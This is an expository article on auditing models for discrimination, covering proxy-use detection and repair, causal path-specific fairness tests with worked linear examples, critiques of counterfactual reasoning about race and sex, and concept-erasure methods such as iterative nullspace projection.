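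In this case the auditor could have found the problem more easily by comparing the two groups' interview rates, 97.2% and 2.8%. The search is more useful when something hides the difference in outcomes. Suppose half the applicants, independently of everything else, have already taken jobs elsewhere. The employer invites available applicants to interview if the majority vote is 1, and unavailable applicants if it is 0. The employer now invites 50% of each group, so the decision has no association with A. But among available applicants, the rates are still 97.2% and 2.8%. The vote inside the program still has an association of 0.69 and an influence of 0.5, so the search finds it. Datta and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a retailer disguises its targeting of pregnant women by also advertising to other customers who won't see the advertisements.

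A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), found a faint version of this pattern in data from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about promotions in the New Haven fire department. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The data covered only 118 firefighters, so these small differences could easily be due to chance.

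### The detection and repair algorithms

The detection algorithm has four steps.

1. Write the model as a program made of arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else statements. A decision tree becomes a set of nested if-then-else statements.
2. List every expression in the program. If an expression occurs several times, consider every subset of its occurrences. Treat sums as unordered, so that X₁ + X₃ counts as a part of X₁ + X₂ + X₃.
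3. Compute each expression's association and influence from a dataset that includes A. Influence involves pairs of people, so on a large dataset the auditor uses a random sample of pairs. About 18,400 pairs are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.
4. Report every expression that meets both thresholds.

Datta and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports every expression that meets their definition and no others, provided the data represent the population. With thousands of expressions, some will appear associated with A by chance, so they recommend confirming each finding on separate data.

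A person then decides whether each reported use is acceptable. If it isn't, the repair algorithm tries replacing the offending expression, and each of those near it in turn, with a constant. Among the replacements that bring the violation below a threshold, it keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least, then searches the program again. Each replacement shrinks the program, so the process must end, and when it does, no unacceptable uses remain above the thresholds.

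The researchers tested this on Adult, the standard income dataset, which has about 48,000 rows of American census data. They imagined a financial firm that wanted to find customers with high incomes without relying on marital status, so they withheld marital status and trained a decision tree on the rest. The search found a strong proxy in a feature called "relationship", which is little more than a finer-grained version of marital status.

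The researchers deleted that feature and retrained the tree. The new tree's predictions had a low association with marital status, but the search found another proxy inside it, with association and influence of about 0.1. It combined three features: age of 31 or under, one value of the sex variable, and capital losses of no more than $1,882.50. Deleting all three could have made the model much less accurate, so the researchers repaired the tree instead. The repair left most of the tree unchanged, and no expression exceeded the thresholds afterwards.

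To measure how much repair changes a model's predictions, they took a decision tree that predicted Portuguese students' grades and inserted, at random positions, a second tree that predicted the students' alcohol consumption. The search found the inserted proxy every time. After repair, the share of predictions that matched the unrepaired model fell roughly in proportion to the proxy's influence. In the toy model, which has no information except copies of A, repair would continue until the model selected everybody or nobody for an interview.

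Repair does not always remove the offending expression. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues reused the Adult data, this time with gender as the forbidden consideration. "Relationship" was again the main proxy, since two of its values are "husband" and "wife". The algorithm left the test on "relationship" at the top of the tree and replaced a test on education further down, which greatly reduced the influence of "relationship". The repaired tree satisfies the thresholds, but a firm might struggle to explain to a regulator why its model still checks whether an applicant is a wife.

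In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes an alternative to both deleting and repairing a feature that acts as a proxy. The method keeps the feature but adds a correction, computed from the person's other features, until no range of the adjusted feature's values reveals the group too strongly. In synthetic data, when the original feature was highly predictive, the adjusted feature kept 68% to 90% of the predictive benefit that deletion would have lost. But the final model also receives the other features. If it is flexible enough to learn the correction, it can subtract the correction and recover the original feature, so the full set of inputs reveals just as much about the group as before. The method is designed only to limit what each feature reveals by itself, which is not enough when the encoding is redundant.

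### A faster search for linear models

Checking every expression quickly becomes impractical. A model that adds up 90 weighted inputs has 2⁹⁰ subsets of terms, more than 10²⁷. Even these subsets don't cover every possible proxy, because a sum that includes only half of one term may track A better than a sum that includes all or none of it.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to search all of these combinations at once. For a model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, they define a *component* as

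P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

so that each α is the fraction of a term that the component includes. Association is the squared correlation between P and A. Influence is Var(P) / Var(Ŷ), which follows from the random-replacement idea if the auditor measures the squared change in the output instead of counting changed decisions.

Suppose the toy model's score were the sum of its three copies. The full sum would again be a stronger proxy than any of its parts, with an association of 0.84 and an influence of 1, compared with 0.64 and 0.15 for a single copy.

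Geometrically, each variable is an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the angle between two arrows shows how closely the variables correlate. Components associated strongly enough with A lie inside a cone around A's arrow, or around its opposite if the correlation is negative. The auditor looks for the longest component inside either cone, and a proxy exists if that component is long enough to meet the influence threshold.

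Finding the longest arrow is not a convex problem, so an optimiser can return a solution that isn't the best. Yeom and colleagues therefore replace the length of the component with the sum of the lengths of its terms, which is never smaller. This gives a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly. If this overestimate is below the threshold, the model contains no proxy. If it is above the threshold, there may be one, and the auditor has to calculate the actual influence of the components the search returns.

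Yeom and colleagues tried both versions on two datasets, and each search took less than a second. One dataset came from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The maximum influence was 0.88 among components with an association with race of at least 0.01, but only 0.04 among those with an association of at least 0.04. The researchers concluded that the model had no strong proxies for race. However, they had no access to the model and instead tested a linear imitation that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores, so they could have missed a proxy that contributed to the other 20%.

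The researchers trained the other model themselves, to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. The forbidden consideration was the difference between the Black and white percentages of a community's population. No single input had an association with it above 0.73, but the search found a combination of 58 inputs with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked inputs one at a time against an association threshold of 0.8 would have found no proxies.

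Another component of the crime model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the final prediction. Other parts of the model cancelled most of this variation. Whether such a component is a serious violation depends on how one views Tschantz's example of two features that cancel out. Large opposing weights are also common in linear models with many similar inputs, and an auditor may not learn much from them about how the model treats the communities it is applied to.

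### Thresholds, labels and exemptions

Auditors have no agreed values for ε and δ. Datta and colleagues used a prohibited region around 0.1 for both in the marital-status example. Yeom and colleagues advise against going much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 on their scale corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Sharma reports that American lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and that regulators have not told them where to draw the lines. Tschantz adds that some learning algorithms use every feature that helps even slightly, so a strict threshold would implicate all of them. Tschantz suggests that auditors examine the largest uses first.

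A single threshold can also hide harm to a small group, because association and influence are averages over the whole population. Sharma generated data in which 20% of people belonged to a protected group and only 1% had a certain feature value. About 74% of the people with that value were group members, but the mutual information between the feature and the group, which Datta and colleagues normalise to measure association, was just 0.009. Influence would also be low, because randomly replacing the feature's value would change only about 2% of outcomes even if the feature alone determined the decision.

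Sharma instead looks for the range of values with the highest share of group members and compares that share with a threshold adjusted for the group's size. Without the adjustment, rare groups get less protection. If a rule flags a feature when its values make membership 95% likely, those values must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members when the group is half the population, but over 600 times as common when the group is 3%. The test measures only capacity and examines one feature at a time, so it can complement the search for proxy use but not replace it.

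All these methods also need each person's value of A, and American lenders usually have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Errors in the estimates make the groups look more alike, so a proxy can seem weaker than it is. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate. Datta and colleagues accept that auditors may have to infer a sensitive trait to check that a model isn't inferring it, and defend this because the auditor's purpose is different.

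Some proxies may also be legitimate. In the student data, the search found that studying for less than a certain number of hours was a proxy for alcohol use, but study time is plainly relevant to grades. In a model for advertising contraceptives in Indonesia, it found that low education was a proxy for being Muslim, which seems harder to justify. The algorithm cannot tell these cases apart, but it identifies a specific expression for a person to judge.

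Yeom and colleagues automate part of this judgement by letting the auditor exempt one input, such as a record of prior convictions. A proxy is exempt if it stops being a proxy without that input and is not much more closely associated with A than the input alone is. The limit on association is needed because a permitted input can combine with a harmless-looking one to reveal A exactly. In the Chicago model, once they exempted gang membership, every remaining proxy had an association with race below 0.033. But if the police recorded gang membership more readily for Black residents, the exemption would cover that bias too. In the crime model, exempting one input made little difference because other inputs could form proxies that were nearly as strong.

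### Why the developer has to be honest

The search depends on how the developer wrote the program. Datta and colleagues prove that any definition of proxy use must have this dependence if it meets four reasonable conditions. First, a model that uses A explicitly must count as using it. Second, replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it must not change the verdict. Third, adding an input that the model ignores must not change the verdict either. Fourth, a model whose inputs are independent of A must not count as using A.

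These conditions conflict if the verdict depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. Let X and A be independent coin tosses, and let Y be 1 when they differ. A model that receives Y and A and outputs 1 when Y and A differ uses A explicitly. But if Y is computed from X and A, the output always equals X, which is independent of A. The conditions therefore require the model both to use A and not to use it. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the definition to the program's text, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts.

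A dishonest developer can exploit this. In the disguised hiring rule, the developer could split applicants into eight groups, first by two irrelevant details, such as whether the application number is odd, and then by availability, and write the majority vote differently for each group. Each version would affect one applicant in eight and have an influence of 0.06. Any larger expression would mix available and unavailable applicants and have no association with A. With both thresholds at 0.1, the search would find nothing, even though the program would make the same decisions as before. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation misses individually weak proxies that are strong in combination, and they assume that the developer is not trying to evade the search.

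Ordinary training could produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive. Training does not require a neural network to gather its information about A into one expression, so that information may be spread across thousands of units.

### Proxies among a language model's features

Datta and colleagues' programming language can express a neural network, but the resulting program would be too large to search, so researchers need units larger than single arithmetic operations. A sparse autoencoder may provide them. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as legal language or a particular country.

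In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) applied something close to the two conditions to such features in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They asked the model to assign a race or gender to names, where the association is real, and to professions, where it is a stereotype. They then ranked the features in each layer by correlation with the demographic label and by estimated effect on the model's answer, took the top 100 from each ranking, and switched off different sets to see what changed. Features in both top 100s are the nearest equivalent of proxy use, although the researchers selected them by rank rather than by a fixed threshold.

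Switching off the features in both sets could increase racial stereotyping by more than 95%, measured by how far the labels given to professions departed from an even split. It should have reduced stereotyping if proxy use worked in the language model as it does in a decision tree. Switching off the features with the most influence on the race-name task, whether or not they correlated with race, reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and made the model only slightly worse at recognising names. Many of the most influential features responded to formal or technical language rather than to race.

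Shan and Mueller conclude that the model's racial stereotypes are deeply entangled with its ability to recognise race. Part of the reason may be redundancy, with other features taking over when the researchers switched off the obvious ones, but the intervention may also have disrupted the model. Either way, scoring features separately did not identify a set that was safe to remove. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also found that language models spread information about race and ethnicity across many internal features, which respond to geography, language, culture and history as well as to explicit labels.

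An auditor would therefore need to search combinations of features, as Yeom and colleagues do for linear models. Their guarantee that no proxy exists relies on the output being a weighted sum of the inputs, which is not true of a language model. For now, searching a language model's features can reveal a proxy but cannot rule one out.

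## Separating permitted from prohibited causal paths

A search for proxy use produces a list of expressions, and someone must then decide which are acceptable. In a causal test, that decision comes first: the auditor lists the paths by which the forbidden consideration could affect the decision and marks each as permitted or prohibited. The auditor then measures the *path-specific effect*, the part of the consideration's effect that travels along the prohibited paths.

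### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If race affects where people live and a lender considers postcodes, the graph contains the path race → postcode → decision. Postcode is a *mediator* on this path, and both postcode and decision are *descendants* of race. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which can make them correlate even if neither affects the other.

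The arrows describe what would happen if someone set a variable to a value, which can differ from what the data show when the variable already has that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, and so about rain and how slippery the pavement is. But if you turn it on yourself, you learn nothing about the season. An *intervention* therefore sets a variable to a value and deletes the arrows into it, leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

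A *counterfactual* asks what would have happened to a particular person. The auditor uses the person's record to estimate the unrecorded influences on their features, changes the forbidden factor A, and recalculates all of A's descendants with those influences unchanged. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues used this idea to define a fair decision. A decision D is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x in group a,

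P(D = d had A been a | X = x, A = a) = P(D = d had A been a′ | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision d and every other group a′. One way to satisfy this is to use only features that are not descendants of A, as *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) notes.

This test is more demanding than a paired test that changes one signal. If A causes all three features in the toy model, changing A flips every copy and reverses every decision, whereas only 18% of decisions change when the auditor flips one copy.

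### Why some paths may be permitted

Counterfactual fairness prohibits every route from A to the decision, which can be too strict. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, the gap disappeared, and women sometimes did slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

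The simplest graph of the case has two paths, sex → admission and sex → department → admission. The auditor measures the *direct effect*, which follows the first path, by keeping each woman's choice of department and changing only the sex the admissions committee sees. The rest of the total effect is the *indirect effect*, which goes through department. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) regard the indirect effect as fair, so they want a criterion that counts only the direct effect against the university.

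The admissions data cannot establish that the department path is fair. If a university deliberately gave fewer places to departments that women preferred, women would be disadvantaged through the same path, and many people would object.

### Changing the factor along some paths only

*Path-specific fairness* requires the decision to stay the same, on average, when A changes only along the prohibited paths. If Π is the set of prohibited paths, the condition is

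E[D with A changed to a′ along Π | W] = E[D | W]

where W is the information about applicants within which the auditor makes the comparison. If W contains all the observed features and Π contains every path, this is the same as counterfactual fairness.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the left-hand side for an imaginary college. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score. The college sees only race and the score. It allows race to affect admission through preparation, but not through advantages such as test coaching, so the prohibited path is race → opportunities → score → decision.

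| Variable | Actual calculation | With race changed along the prohibited path |
|---|---|---|
| Race | a | a′ |
| Opportunities | From a | From a′ |
| Preparation | From actual opportunities | From actual opportunities |
| Test score | From actual opportunities and preparation | From changed opportunities and actual preparation |
| Decision | From a and actual score | From a and changed score |

The calculation goes through the variables in causal order. Along each arrow, it passes the changed value if the arrow is on the prohibited path and the original value otherwise. The college permits the direct path from race to decision, perhaps for affirmative action, so the decision still uses the applicant's actual race.

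### A total of zero can hide an effect

Suppose an employer's model computes a score from three features, each of which depends on A and on its own independent noise:

Q = A + noise
P = 2A + noise
R = A + noise
Score = 3Q + P − 5R

The model does not receive A. The effect along each path is A's effect on the feature multiplied by the feature's weight in the score.

| Path | Calculation | Effect of changing A from 0 to 1 |
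|---|---|---|
| A → Q → score | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| A → P → score | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| A → R → score | 1 × (−5) | −5 |
| All paths | 3 + 2 − 5 | 0 |

An applicant with A = 1, Q = 1.5, P = 1.6 and R = 0.8 scores 2.1. The noise terms for Q, P and R must be 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2. Had A been 0, the features would have equalled their noise terms and the score would still have been 2.1. But if the change in A affects the score only through P, then P falls to −0.4 and the score falls to 0.1. With a cut-off of 1, the applicant would lose the interview.

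Removing A from the input doesn't change the score, which has no term for A. A test of the total effect also shows no difference between the groups. Their score distributions are identical, and the model is even counterfactually fair to every individual. But if Q and R are legitimate qualifications and P measures how typical a name is of one group, the model fails a path-specific test by 2 points.

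The verdict also depends on how the auditor combines the paths. If all three are prohibited, their effects sum to zero and the model passes, although it would fail if any one of them were prohibited alone. The auditor should therefore report each path's effect as well as the sum.

### Carrying out the test

An audit of this kind has five steps.

1. Draw the graph, including common causes that nobody recorded.
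2. Classify each path as permitted or prohibited, and write down the reasons before seeing any results.
3. Check whether the available data can determine the effects.
4. Estimate the effect along each path, with its margin of error.
5. Vary the assumptions that are most open to doubt and see whether the verdict changes.

The third step may show that the analysis is impossible. If an unrecorded variable affects both a mediator and the decision, ordinary regression cannot separate the paths, and statisticians call the effect *non-identifiable*. The college example has a less obvious problem, because its calculation gives the same applicant two levels of opportunity, one for preparation and another for the test. Nobody ever observes both for one person, so even randomly assigning A would not identify the effect without further assumptions about how the variables combine.

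A model is easier to audit than a committee in some ways. Its output depends only on its inputs, so an unrecorded trait such as aptitude can influence the decision only through them. The auditor can also run the model on any input. How A affects the inputs remains uncertain.

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies the fourth step to résumé screening by estimating the effects along the paths. Its 60,884 résumés for five occupations were generated from American population statistics, so that gender, race, education, experience, name and state were related roughly as they are in reality. Language models and vision-language models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The paper classes the path through education and experience as business necessity and the path through name and state as redlining. These two sets of mediators may affect each other, so the result could depend on which set changes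 first, and the paper therefore averages over both orders.

Their estimator extends one from *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025). It combines models that predict the score from an applicant's attributes with models that predict the applicant's group. The estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning its error depends on the products of the two kinds of models' errors, so it can be accurate even if one kind is poor.

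In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and attribute, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but cancelled, leaving a total near zero. For construction labourers, for example, Mistral-7B had an estimated direct effect of 2.43 points in women's favour and an indirect effect of 2.67 points in men's, which left men with a statistically insignificant advantage of 0.24 points. This appears to be the same cancellation as in the linear example, now in a real language model, but the estimates need to be interpreted with caution.

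Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not state gender or race, and they conclude that the models inferred the attribute and used it. But a model that sees only text cannot respond to gender if the text stays the same, so the true direct effect should be zero. If a model infers gender from a name, the effect belongs to the path through names. The nonzero estimates probably arose because the estimator used broad categories. It sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, states into four regions, and education into three levels. The estimator would count any effect of differences within these categories as "direct", whether it came from a name or a qualification.

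The categories could also explain some of the cancellation. Gender and the gender category of a name are nearly duplicates, and a fitted model can give such variables large opposing effects. In the Mistral example, the estimated effect through name and state was 2.43 points in men's favour, which almost exactly offset the direct effect. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their method on models with a known bias along a known path.

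### Correcting the prohibited part

Once an auditor finds a prohibited effect, the developer could delete the mediator, but this also discards any legitimate information it carries. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct the mediator for each person. They estimate the person's noise terms, set A to a baseline value along the unfair arrows, and recalculate the features and the decision.

In the linear example with A = 0 as the baseline, the method subtracts 2 from P for everyone with A = 1 and leaves Q and R unchanged, so the applicant's corrected P is −0.4. This preserves the individual variation in their P, unlike an earlier method that averaged over all the affected features. For non-linear cases, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to estimate the noise. If those estimates still depend on A, the correction will leave some of the prohibited effect.

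Correction can also widen the gap between groups. In the example, applicants with A = 1 now score 2 points lower on average, because the effect through P no longer offsets the effects through Q and R. Anyone who classified Q and R as permitted has to accept this gap or reconsider the classification.

### A regulator's version

A regulator may prefer a fairness rule that does not require a complete model of society. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes one for a bank that wants approval for its lending system. The regulator names the sensitive variables, and the bank can ask for exemptions, called *allowed variables*. Salary might be one, if the bank can show a business necessity. The system is fair if changing the sensitive variables never changes the decision when the allowed variables are held at their actual values. This must hold for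 each applicant, not just on average.

In the linear example with a cut-off, the system passes if no variable is allowed, because the three effects cancel. If the regulator allows Q and R, the system fails, because a change in A now moves the score by 2 through P. Chockler and Halpern also point out that adding an exemption can turn a fair system into an unfair one. In their example, a bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. All the women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all the men have high salaries and high impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. But once the regulator allows salary, the test includes the case of a man with high impulsivity and a woman's low salary. The bank would refuse him, so the system fails.

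Fixing an allowed variable is less precise than classifying paths, because it blocks every path through that variable, including any that first pass through a prohibited proxy. For instance, if a biased reference affects salary, allowing salary also exempts the reference's effect through salary.

The rule needs a second check because a proxy may not be a descendant of the sensitive variable in the bank's own system. Suppose the system reads social media to find out which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects this in the world, but in the software it is just another input, so changing the field for religion leaves it untouched. Chockler and Halpern therefore require the regulator to check that no set of disallowed inputs reveals the sensitive variable. For every combination of values y that enough applicants share, the test is

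|P(A = a) − P(A = a | Y = y)| / sd(A) < ε

where sd(A) is the standard deviation of A and ε is the regulator's threshold. A second version asks whether the disallowed inputs add anything to what the allowed ones already reveal. This catches inputs that are revealing only in combination with an allowed one, a problem that Yeom and colleagues' limit on exemptions also addresses.

The regulator must also know how the bank computes each input. A bank permitted to convert salaries into internal units could set the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, and an allowed variable would then encode gender exactly.

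Deciding whether a system is fair to every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Checking whether it is fair to one actual applicant is fast if the sensitive variables have few possible values, so the regulator can test a large sample. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the bank's learning algorithm may detect a proxy that the regulator's cannot, which is the harder problem in practice.

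### When the graph is wrong

Every result so far assumes that the causal graph is correct, which data alone often cannot confirm. Kaddour and colleagues show that some graphs with arrows in opposite directions imply the same statistical independences. Experts can also disagree about which common causes to include. The Berkeley data did not record aptitude, for example. If aptitude affected both the choice of department and the committee's decision, comparing men and women within departments would give a misleading estimate of the direct effect of sex.

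The usual reply is to calculate how wrong the graph would have to be before the verdict changed. In the method from *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), the auditor limits the correlation that hidden causes could create between the variables' noise terms, then finds the largest violation of counterfactual fairness within that limit. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) extends the approach to individual paths and gives upper and lower bounds for each effect. If the bounds for a prohibited path run from −0.1 to 0.1 points under any plausible amount of confounding, the auditor can reasonably treat the effect as small. Bounds of −3 to 3 points would be too wide to support that conclusion.

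This addresses doubts about the strength of a hidden cause well. It helps less when people disagree about what the variables are, or when the graph leaves out a feature the model uses.

### Can race or sex change while everything else stays fixed?

A deeper objection is that the question "what if this person's race had been different?" may have no clear meaning. One version goes back to the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation". On this view, race has no well-defined causal effect because nobody can assign it to a person as a doctor assigns a drug.

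Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a different argument, which would apply even if such a manipulation were possible. Causal graphs assume *modularity*, meaning that each arrow represents a mechanism one could change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race are not separate from their supposed effects. Part of being Catholic, for example, is belonging to a religion with a pope and Sunday Mass. If all Catholics attended synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, so one cannot treat attending Mass as a separate effect of Catholicism.

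Similarly, they argue, the social meaning of being a woman partly consists in patterns such as who applies to study mathematics. These patterns also make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who disliked attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but would not commit the same kind of wrong, because earlobes have no social significance. On this view, a graph that isolates the "direct effect of sex" removes the facts that make the effect matter. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already argued that measuring a "treatment effect of race" is a mistaken way to look for discrimination. She holds that the concept of discrimination both describes and evaluates, so detecting it requires a moral theory and an account of what constitutes the group.

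*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) summarises two of several replies. Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the *perception* of race, which an experimenter can change by putting a different name on a résumé. Sen and Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can change individually. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since questioned the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment.

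In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reply that race can be a cause even though it is socially constructed. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Red is a more abstract description of the same fact, so an object can't change from red to blue and stay crimson, but its redness can still cause the peck. Race, they argue, is likewise an abstract description of lower-level features and social relations. Changing race means changing some of these, and race can be a cause even though it can't be separated from them. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the modularity assumption in another way, using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which trace a difference back to different background conditions instead of overriding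 the factor itself.

The abstraction reply seems right about causation, but it leaves most of the auditor's original problem unsolved. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still specify which features constitute race, and that different specifications lead to different verdicts. If choosing a humanities department is part of the social meaning of being a woman, then penalising that choice is a way of penalising women, and the path through department choice at Berkeley is not clearly permitted.

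The objection is therefore strongest when the auditor classifies the paths. It is much weaker when the auditor asks only how a model responds to a name or a college in its input, because the auditor can change the text without changing anybody's race. It barely applies to forbidden considerations such as which company made a product.

### The cost of satisfying the criterion

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, that policies satisfying these criteria tend to be bad. They consider decision-makers who each assign a value u(x) to admitting an applicant with features x and who may admit at most a fraction b of applicants. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy within the same limit gives every decision-maker a strictly higher expected value.

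For path-specific fairness, their theorem has these conditions:

- For any applicant, the decision-makers agree on whether admission has positive, zero or negative value. Within each group they also rank applicants in the same order, though they may differ in how much they value diversity.
- For each group, some distribution of X gives positive probability to members whom at least one decision-maker values positively. The distribution must be "fine", meaning that u(X) has a probability density for every decision-maker, so the values do not pile up at single points.
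- W has finitely many possible values, and under some fine distribution at least two of them occur with positive probability in every group.

Then, for almost every joint distribution of A and the path-specific counterfactual features in which those features have a joint density, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. Here "almost every" extends to infinite-dimensional spaces the idea that the exceptions have zero volume. The theorem also covers counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness.

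In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, the fair policies produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had. The best policy under path-specific fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

A second theorem explains the lottery. It assumes that X has finitely many values, all with positive probability, and that W = X. Let Z be a summary of X that does not change when A changes along the prohibited paths. Suppose also that, for any x and x′ with the same Z, a person with features x has a positive probability of having features x′ when A changes along those paths to a different group. Then a fair policy can depend on X only through Z.

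The simplest case, in which Z contains no information, shows why. Fairness requires that the highest probability of admission any applicant has equal the average probability across the features that applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same probability. Applying the requirement again, starting from the other group, shows that everyone else must have it too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, a fair policy could select by age but not by test score.

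The second theorem has an exception when changing race would shift every applicant's test score by the same constant, because a fair policy could then use cut-offs that differ by that constant. In the linear example, changing A moves P by exactly 2 for everybody, so Chiappa and Gillam's correction does not end in a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform shifts are rare in practice. The second theorem also does not apply to versions of the criterion in which W contains less than X, though the first theorem usually does.

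How much this matters depends on why the path is prohibited. The theorem compares policies by outcomes that the decision-makers value, such as graduation and diversity, but a prohibition may exist to stop people from pursuing such outcomes by certain means. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that any policy that is not dominated in the weaker sense, where nobody loses and somebody gains, uses a cut-off for each group, and the law may forbid group-specific cut-offs. Still, the theorem is a good reason to check whom a model selects if it is trained to satisfy path-specific fairness exactly. It is a weaker objection to using path-specific effects as a measurement, because an auditor can report an effect of 2 points without recommending that the developer reduce it to zero regardless of the consequences.

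### A missing proxy is a missing path

Redundancy makes the choice of causal graph especially important. Each proxy the model uses for the forbidden consideration is on a path to the decision, so an auditor who omits one from the graph also omits its path. Passing the audit shows only that the prohibited paths in that graph have little effect on the decision.

An omitted mediator can sometimes be detected. Suppose the auditor of the linear model knows about Q and R, which are permitted, but not about P. The paths through Q and R contribute 3 and −5, but the total effect is 0, which leaves 2 points unexplained. These will appear as a direct effect of A, which should be impossible because the model does not receive A. An auditor who sees such a residual should look for a missing mediator.

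But the residual can also be zero even when the score depends on P. If P in the example depends on Q instead of directly on A, with P = 2Q + noise, the score is still 3Q + P − 5R and the total effect of A is still zero. With P missing from the graph, the auditor finds an effect of 5 through Q, an effect of −5 through R and no direct effect. All of A's influence seems to pass through permitted features, although 2 of the 5 points attributed to Q pass through the prohibited P.

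*SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) reduces the need to list every mediator by using a much simpler graph. It applies path-specific fairness to chest X-rays, where nobody could name all the visual signs of a patient's sex or race. The method permits only the path through the true diagnosis and alters the images until a second network, which is given the diagnosis, can no longer predict the patient's group. Any other sign in the image counts as prohibited, whether or not anyone has identified it. This also prohibits medically useful differences that the diagnosis label does not capture, and the result depends on how well the second network can predict the group.

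A single node in the graph can also contain both a permitted and a prohibited signal, as "education" does when a college's name indicates both a degree and the applicant's race. The auditor would then need to split the node into one for the level of education and another for what the college indicates about race, and to split every other such feature the same way.

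## Erasing the consideration from internal representations

*Concept erasure* doesn't require anyone to list the signals that carry the forbidden consideration, unlike scrubbing an input or drawing a causal graph. When a neural network turns a résumé into a representation, the college, the postcode and the name all contribute to one vector. An eraser alters this vector so that a predictor can't recover the consideration from it, and the rest of the model works from the altered version. To fit an eraser, a developer needs a sample of representations labelled with each person's group, but doesn't need to know which words revealed the group.

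### Two definitions of guardedness

A representation *guards* a concept if no predictor of a stated class can recover the concept better than chance. Researchers commonly make this precise in two ways. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) measures accuracy, so a representation guards gender if no classifier in the class beats always guessing the more common gender. *LEACE* (2023) uses expected loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Under this definition, a representation *linearly guards* a concept if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Developers normally train linear classifiers with convex losses.

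The second definition has a simple test. *LEACE* proves that a representation x linearly guards A if and only if every group has the same mean vector:

E[x | A = a] = E[x] for every a

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's mean vector. If all the groups share a mean, the predictor can therefore do no better than always giving its output for that mean, which is a constant prediction. The other half shows that if the means differ, a linear predictor trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can use the difference to do better than any constant prediction.

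### Removing directions one at a time

The method in *Null It Out* is *iterative nullspace projection*. The developer trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept, then removes each vector's component along w:

x ← x − w (w·x) / (w·w)

The classifier now gives everyone the same score. But a new classifier can often still predict the concept from other directions, so the developer repeats the training and projection until no trained classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. To apply the result to a finished network, the developer inserts the combined projection before the last layer and retrains only that layer.

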